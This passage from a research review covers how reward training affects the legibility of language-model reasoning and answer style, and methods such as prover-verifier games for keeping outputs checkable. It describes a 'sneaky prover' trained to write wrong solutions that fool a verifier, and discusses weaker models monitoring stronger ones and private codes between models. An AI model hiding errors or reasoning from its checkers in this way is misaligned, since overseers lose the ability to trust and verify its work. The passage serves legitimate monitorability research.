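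Earlier studies also cut reasoning short. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) asked the same model for its answer after each cut to test whether that answer was already fixed. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, gave partial reasoning from 12 models to weaker ones and found that the reasoning of more accurate models tended to help the weaker models less (correlation −0.39). Sullivan and Koller based their test partly on this design.

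A negative gap in the table means the reward-trained model was less legible than the supervised one. "Sibling" readers are the other four runs of the same model with the same kind of training.

| | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after supervised fine-tuning | 32% | 24% | 63% |
| Accuracy after reward training | 23% | 12% | 79% |
| Legibility gap, chat models as readers | −0.24 | −0.17 | +0.02 |
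| Same, at matched accuracy | −0.28 | −0.18 | +0.01 |
| Legibility gap, siblings as readers | −0.17 | −0.09 | +0.56 |
| Same, at matched accuracy | −0.15 | −0.14 | +0.39 |

To match the models on accuracy, Sullivan and Koller used an earlier checkpoint of whichever one was more accurate. This did not shrink the gaps for Llama and Gemma when chat models were the readers, so the supervised models' higher accuracy doesn't explain those gaps.

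Each gap is an area under a curve across the cut points. The sizes make sense only if each cut counts as one unit. Otherwise, Qwen's +0.56 would need an average difference of about 60 percentage points, including at the early cuts, where readers can hardly guess. With each cut as one unit, Llama's −0.24 is an average difference of two or three percentage points per cut.

The published samples are consistent with a small effect. After reward training, Llama wrote stiff sentences such as "The number of customers who bought 1 DVD each is 3," and Gemma wrote "Chicken sausages are 38" twice in a row. Both examples are easy to read, and Sullivan and Koller accept that the drift is far milder than in frontier models.

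Style may also explain part of the gap. The supervised models imitated GSM8K's own solutions, and the readers had probably been trained on many similar ones. The readers might therefore guess better from text in that style than from equally clear text in another.

Two further checks showed that the models used the reasoning they wrote. For nearly all of them, the probability of the final answer rose as more of the reasoning became available. When Sullivan and Koller replaced the reasoning with a passage of similar length from another question, that probability dropped sharply, by about 0.6 to 0.7 for the reward-trained Llama models. The drop should have been small if the text had helped only by giving the models more tokens to compute with.

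### Separate runs and separate habits

The reward-trained Llama and Gemma runs were worse at reading each other's output than the supervised runs were. Sullivan and Koller conclude that each run drifted in its own direction. If so, a second model trained on the same data might not help monitor the first.

The comparison does not fully support this. Outside readers also found the reward-trained text harder, so siblings would have had trouble with it even if every run had picked up the same habits. For both models, the gap was somewhat smaller when the readers were siblings than when they were chat models, which could mean that the runs shared some habits. But changing the readers also changed who read the supervised text. Settling the question would require giving each reward-trained text to both a sibling and an equally capable outsider.

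### New tasks as the cause

Qwen differed from the other two before training began. After answering a question, base models go on to make up another one and answer that too, but the checker grades only the last answer. Qwen's first answer was right 41% of the time, and its last answer was right in another 20% of cases. It could therefore reach 61% just by learning to stop, and it finished at 79%. By the same count, Llama rose from 8% to 23% and Gemma from 3% to 12%, so most of their gains had to come from something new.

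Sullivan and Koller conclude that drift is a side effect of discovering new behaviour. If a model can already do a task, reward training can make its existing good answers more frequent, which is what *RL's Razor* means by the nearest solution. But a model that can't yet do the task has to explore, and the reward does nothing to keep its wording fixed as it explores.

This is plausible, but Qwen is the only model in the contrasting condition, and its result could also be explained by its larger size, different family or much higher starting accuracy. Gemma also fits the hypothesis poorly. It started with the lowest accuracy, so the task was newest to it, yet it drifted less than Llama. Sullivan and Koller suggest that Gemma changed little because it rarely got a right answer to learn from. But if a new task can lead to either more drift or less, the hypothesis is hard to refute. A better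 test would train the same model on a familiar task and a new one, using more datasets than GSM8K and larger readers than the ones here, which had 0.5 to 1 billion parameters.

Other studies give partial support. *Cross-lingual Collapse* (2025) found that harder training questions could make a model switch from the question's language to the one that dominated its pretraining. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju, 2026) studied cases in which answer-only rewards made reasoning more informative about how the model worked, and attributed the improvement mainly to a narrower range of responses and more attention to the prompt. A narrower range would also explain why the Qwen runs read each other so well.

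Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, reported results that are harder to reconcile with the hypothesis. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on 40 tasks and had GPT-4o mini answer from the model's reasoning, once with the question and once without it. They counted the reasoning as sufficient by itself if the two answers matched. Sufficiency fell on 17 tasks and rose reliably only where accuracy had improved by more than 50 points. If large accuracy gains are a sign of new behaviour, these results link new behaviour to clearer reasoning.

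The two studies use different baselines, since Yu and colleagues compare each model with itself before training rather than with a supervised model. Their results also suggest a different reason for uninformative text. On the tasks where the reasoning was least useful, a model trained to answer directly did about as well, so the reasoning probably decayed because the model did not need it.

### Measured costs of keeping reasoning legible

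Sullivan and Koller did not test the third theorem but plan to do so in a later version. A restraint may reduce real models' performance only slightly or not at all, as in the translation game.

*Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Jiao, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) measured the trade-off on competition mathematics with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. It tested two strengths of KL penalty and a method in which the model writes each solution jointly with a frozen copy of its starting self. A coin flip at each word decides which of the two continues, and the model learns from the joint result. The last column shows how improbable the trained model's reasoning was according to the frozen copy, so lower values mean more legible reasoning.

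| Training | Solved within four attempts | Surprise, nats per token |
|---|---|---|
| Answer-only reward | 55.6% | 0.129 |
| Answer-only reward, stopped earlier | 53.1% | 0.114 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.001 | 55.2% | 0.131 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.1 | 50.2% | 0.114 |
| Writing with the frozen copy | 54.9% | 0.118 |

The weak penalty had no visible effect. The strong one improved legibility but lowered accuracy by about five points. Stopping earlier gave the same legibility with half the accuracy loss. Writing with the frozen copy kept most of the improvement and lowered accuracy by less than a point. The accuracy figures have standard errors of about two points, so the ranking of the methods is uncertain. A person also may not be able to follow text that a small model can predict.

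How much performance a model loses by keeping its reasoning in one language varies just as much. DeepSeek's language reward slightly lowered a small model's coding scores, while *Cross-lingual Collapse* reports that a similar reward removed up to about 30% of the accuracy gain. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) cites a small model that stopped using the requested language under an answer-only reward. Adding a language reward fixed this without lowering accuracy.

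Yu and colleagues rewarded legibility by adding a point whenever GPT-4o mini, given the model's reasoning, reached the same answer with and without the question. The reasoning became more sufficient and accuracy stayed about the same. A model could have earned the point by copying the question into its reasoning, so they repeated the measurement after removing any paraphrase of the question from the reasoning, and the improvement remained.

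## Dense answers in 2026 models and training for readability

Sullivan and Koller studied reasoning, which most users never see, but in 2026 people also complained about the final answers, especially from coding agents. The University of Waterloo's *Q and A with the Experts* describes a style nicknamed "Claudish", after Anthropic's Claude models, that packs terms like "load-bearing" and "gated on" into very short statements. Yuntian Deng, a computer scientist at the university, built a translator for it.

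In *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) looked for this density in models from several companies. They counted grammatical features that earlier experiments had linked to reading difficulty, then tested whether a length penalty could push a small model towards compressed wording.

### Six features of dense writing

The examples come from the models' own answers.

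| Feature | Example | Difficulty for a reader |
|---|---|---|
| Rare word pairs | "Every behavioral test was verified red" | Unexpected words take longer to read |
| Long grammatical dependencies | "A cat who can always get up and away is" | The reader has to remember "cat" until "is" arrives |
| Stacked nouns | "horror movie soundtrack generator" | The reader has to work out which noun modifies which |
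| Nouns used as verbs | "calendar it" | The word looks like a noun at first |
| Inanimate subjects with animate verbs | "The whole conversation is eating its own tail" | Readers expect a living subject |
| Dropped "that" | "one of the best genres you could pick" | Nothing marks the start of the clause |

Most of these save words. "Calendar it" is shorter than "put it in your calendar", and "verified red" replaces "the test failed on the old code, as it should have".

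### The corpus and its two comparisons

Clark and colleagues collected text from 14 models. Nine were large and recent: four Claude models, three versions of GPT-5.6, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5. The other five were small open models from the Llama and Olmo families. Twelve models each held ten conversations with a simulated user, the nine large ones each looked for bugs in five software projects, and all 14 wrote essays on seven school assignments. The researchers analysed only the replies, not the reasoning or any text the coding agents wrote between actions.

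They compared the replies with similar human writing: film and television subtitles for chat, Stack Exchange posts for coding, and 2,934 highly rated school essays. They also translated every sentence into Japanese and back, which usually keeps the meaning but replaces the wording with more common forms. If a feature becomes rarer after translation, the model could have said the same thing without it.

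| Feature | Large models compared with people | Large models compared with the paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| Rare word pairs | More in all nine | More in nearly all, in every setting |
| Inanimate subjects | More in all nine | Mostly more |
| Long dependencies | Longer in most, in conversation | Mostly longer in chat and coding, but not in essays |
| Stacked nouns | More in most, in conversation | Mostly more in chat and coding, little change in essays |
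| Dropped "that" | More in most, in conversation | Mostly more |
| Nouns used as verbs | No general excess reported | Mostly more |

The models used clauses with an explicit "that" less often than the paraphrases did, so they were omitting the word at a higher rate and not just writing more clauses of this type.

The human comparison is weakest for the two features on which all nine models exceeded people. For these, Clark and colleagues had human figures only from the essays, whose writers were aged about 11 to 18. Adult journalists, like the models, might use rarer word pairs than schoolchildren do. The count of nouns used as verbs includes familiar ones such as "mirrors" and "pooling", which would slow few readers.

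The round trip has a different weakness, since a translator makes any text more conventional, even text written by people. But the translator changed the Llama models' text much less than the large models' text, so this effect can't explain the whole difference.

The Olmo models help show where in training the density appears. The gap between original and paraphrase was small or absent for the base model, larger for the model trained to follow instructions, and largest for the reasoning model, where it matched the gap in the frontier models. All three have 7 billion parameters, so size can't be the cause. But they differ in the examples they were trained to imitate as well as in their rewards, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

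Density can also fall from one version of a frontier model to the next. Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower on density than Opus 5 in 19 of 21 comparisons, and in eight of them the 95% intervals did not overlap. The cause of the improvement is unknown.

### Whether readers slow down

Clark and colleagues counted features and did not test readers. Cekini, Biondi and colleagues (2026), in *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing*, came closer to testing readers by training a network on eye-tracking records to predict how long people spend on each word. They had GPT-5.6 Terra rewrite 496 news articles without dropping any facts, then compared the predicted reading times for each original and its rewrite.

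| Average per article | Human original | Rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 511 | 496 |
| Predicted time per word | 229.9 ms | 233.4 ms |
| Predicted total time | 117.1 s | 115.6 s |

The rewrites took slightly more time per word but slightly less time overall. The more the model shortened an article, the more the predicted time per word tended to rise (correlation −0.46 between the change in word count and the change in time per word).

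Part of that correlation may be arithmetic, because removing a text's easiest words raises the average time per word and can make the text look more demanding. Suppose nine words in a sentence take 240 milliseconds each and a "that" takes 140. The average is 230. Deleting "that" raises the average to 240, although the remaining words are no harder and the total time has fallen.

The effects are also small. The network's typical error on a new text was 15 or 16 milliseconds per word, more than four times the predicted difference. Errors partly cancel over hundreds of pairs, but a consistent error on machine-written text would not. The network could have such an error because it was trained only on data from people reading human-written texts.

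Cekini and colleagues found that words in the rewrites were rarer in general but more predictable in context. This seems to contradict Clark and colleagues, who found the models' word sequences less predictable, but the two teams measured predictability differently. Clark and colleagues used a model that predicts each word from only the two before it, while Cekini and colleagues used a neural network that draws on much more of the text. The first kind of model can give a low probability to an unusual phrase that fits the paragraph well.

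Experts' and models' answers on Colombian law also differ only modestly in readability. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) applied a Spanish readability formula, on which higher scores mean easier text. On simple questions the experts' answers scored 52.5 and the models' 42.8, but on complex questions the scores were nearly equal. Such formulas measure only word and sentence length, so "calendar it" would score as very easy.

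Directly testing whether the features that Clark and colleagues counted make coding agents' replies harder to understand requires human readers. *Controlling Reading Ease with Gaze-Guided Text Generation* (2026) used predictions of eye movements to steer a 3-billion-parameter Llama model towards easier or harder wording. It then tracked the eyes of native and second-language readers as they read the resulting stories, and asked them for ratings. Repeating this study with coding agents' replies, and adding questions about their content, would provide that test.

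### A length penalty in a small model

Clark and colleagues suggest that the density comes from training on mathematics and code, where a checker rewards the answer and there is pressure to keep outputs short. To test whether such pressure can change grammar, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to turn event descriptions into sentences. One description listed a mailing event with "he", "a book" and "the kids". Both "He mailed the kids a book" and "He mailed a book to the kids" counted as correct, but the second is one token longer.

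The reward was

R = correct · well-formed − λ · tokens

where the first two terms are 1 or 0 and λ is the penalty per token. With λ = 0.03, a correct ten-token sentence earns 0.70 and a nine-token one earns 0.73. The team tried four values of λ, including zero, with a KL coefficient β of either 0 or 0.04, and trained each combination three times.

If the short version saves one token, its odds relative to the long one are multiplied by exp(λ/β) at the optimum under a KL penalty. The table shows the predicted effect for a model that initially uses both versions equally often.

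| λ | Factor with β = 0.04 | Share of short versions at the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 0.01 | 1.3 | 56% |
| 0.03 | 2.1 | 68% |
| 0.1 | 12 | 92% |

With β = 0 there is no such limit, and any positive λ favours using the short version every time.

In the experiment without the KL penalty, the model dropped "that" in over 98% of cases at every positive λ in the two trained constructions where it was optional ("the book the professor wrote" and "knew the answer was wrong"). With the KL penalty, the share of short versions still rose with λ, but more gradually. People are more likely to include "that" when the words after it are hard to predict, so a model that always drops it removes help where readers need it most.

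In the runs with neither penalty, the model ended up using the short version anywhere from 0% to 100% of the time, depending on the random seed. The reward was the same for both versions, so the outcome depended on chance, much as Sullivan and Koller suggest for separate runs with an answer-only reward. The length penalty pushed the model toward the short version.

The habit spread slightly beyond the trained constructions. The models also preferred to drop "that" in untrained phrases such as "sure that" and "so that". The team tested four less similar choices, and only one shifted. Without the KL penalty, the models came to prefer "the old house's roof" to "the roof of the old house". The models did not move from passive to active sentences or from "in order to" to "to". The choice between "all of the cookies" and "all the cookies" had little room to shift because the original model nearly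 always used the short form.

Clark and colleagues left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation. With that division, even a tiny length penalty could strongly affect tasks that a model has already mastered, and so could DeepSeek's language reward.

### Why the cause in frontier models remains open

The experiment shows that a length penalty can change a model's grammar while its answers stay correct. It does not show that this happened to Claude or GPT. "He mailed the kids a book" is ordinary English and no harder to read than the longer version. The training task also gave the model little chance to stack nouns or turn them into verbs, the habits readers complain about.

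Outsiders also don't know how strongly training pushed these models to be brief, or whether that pressure applied to the reasoning, the answer or both. An answer checker alone does not produce short text, as R1-Zero's long reasoning shows. Human feedback has usually pushed towards longer answers, so Clark and colleagues think answer checkers are the more likely source of compression. But a coding model could also have learned a clipped style from programmers' notes. A length penalty can also have effects that a count of grammatical features would miss, such as the overconfidence Lamparth and colleagues found.

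The most convincing test would be to train one large model with and without length pressure and count the same features in both versions. Clark and colleagues lacked the computing power for this, but the companies that build such models could do it.

### Rewarding solutions that a weaker model can check

Developers could instead reward a model for being understood. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues tried this at OpenAI with models from the GPT-4 family and school mathematics problems (*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, 2024).

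Training at first rewarded only correct answers, with a small KL penalty. Accuracy rose, but the solutions got longer as the model solved each problem in several ways, and later became largely unintelligible. With no length penalty, the model drifted towards writing more text, the opposite of what Clark and colleagues saw.

Their remedy was a game between a large model, the prover, and a verifier that had taken about a thousandth of the computation to pretrain. Each round has two phases:

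1. The verifier learns to tell right solutions from wrong ones, using the provers' solutions from all earlier rounds.
2. The prover trains against that verifier in two roles. In the helpful role it should write correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and in the sneaky role it should write wrong ones that the verifier accepts.

The reward depends on how far the verifier's score for a solution is above the average for that problem. For a solution that scores 0.8 above average, the helpful prover gets 0.8 if the solution is correct and −0.8 if it is wrong. The sneaky prover gets the reverse. Either prover gets −1 for a solution that scores at or below the average.

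The sneaky prover also makes a private code less useful. Without it, a helpful prover and a verifier that learns from it could settle on some marker for correct solutions, as the agents in the picture game did with "Mike has a hat". But the sneaky prover can copy the marker, and the next verifier then learns to ignore it. Consistent with this, a very small network could tell helpful solutions from sneaky ones almost perfectly at the end of the first round, but did little better than chance in the last round.

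A much smaller verifier, pretrained with a ten-thousandth of the prover's computation, made training unstable, and the prover filled its solutions with phrases like "let us define some useful concepts". When the verifier was as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to read.

### Results with people and the accuracy given up

In OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), Kirchner and colleagues gave 75 people 45 seconds per solution to judge whether it was correct, and collected 15,983 judgements. People made nearly twice as many errors on solutions from the model heavily trained for correctness as on less optimised ones, and they also took longer. With the helpful prover, they became faster and more accurate over the rounds, and by the end they judged its solutions as well as they judged those from before reward training.

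The time limit makes it hard to separate the effects of clarity and length. A long solution is harder to check in 45 seconds even if every line is clear, and the model trained for correctness wrote longer solutions. People with more time might have made fewer mistakes.

The helpful prover's accuracy improved only about half as much under the game as it did when training rewarded correctness alone. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put accuracy at about 60% with the game and 80% with correctness-only training. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a "legibility tax", and it is a tax in the sense of reward given up. They acknowledge that their estimate may be too high, partly because they could have stopped the correctness-only training earlier, when the model's output was more readable, though they knew of no principled way to choose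 the stopping point.

The game also produced a sneaky prover that is good at hiding mistakes. People caught fewer of its errors in later rounds, but this result comes from a pilot study that the team considers potentially flawed. The method needs problems with known answers, and the team tested it only on school mathematics.

### Separating the solution from the explanation

Kirchner and colleagues suggested letting one model solve the problem without constraints on how it does so, and training another to explain the result. Kim and Lee built such a system from two 7-billion-parameter Llama models. They trained the solver for correctness and froze it, then trained the second model, the translator, to rewrite each solution so that a small verifier could check it, while keeping the solver's answer. The translator lost reward if it made a wrong answer convincing.

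| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Single model trained in the original game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so the tax almost disappeared. The single model lost far more accuracy here than in OpenAI's experiment, perhaps because it could not reason before writing its proof. The last row therefore probably exaggerates the advantage of separating the solver from the translator. Kim and Lee did not test the explanations on people. Even a clear explanation might not describe how the solver reached its answer, so it would be more useful for checking the result than for monitoring the solver's reasoning.

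In *Tandem Training for Language Models*, West, Anderson and colleagues (2025) trained a single model that had to share the writing with a weaker, frozen one. Jiao and colleagues later tested this approach on harder problems. The stronger model had learned a special notation for arithmetic that the weaker one did not use. Within 20 updates, the share of its solutions with that notation fell from 99% to zero. Its accuracy started at 39% and stayed above the weaker model's 24%.

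The method adapts the text to whichever partner the developer chooses. When the partner worked in German or Serbian, the stronger model moved towards that language. Whether people find the result clearer depends on how well the partner represents them. Neither West and colleagues nor Kim and Lee tested human readers.

Training for brevity is also a poor way to get this kind of readability. Roytburg and colleagues found that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b was among the more concise and less repetitive reasoners of the 12 models they compared, but its reasoning ranked eleventh for helping weaker models reach the right answer. Kimi K2's reasoning, which was long and repetitive, ranked first. Scores from existing open reward models did not track how much the reasoning helped weaker models, so training against one of them would be unlikely to make reasoning more helpful in this way.
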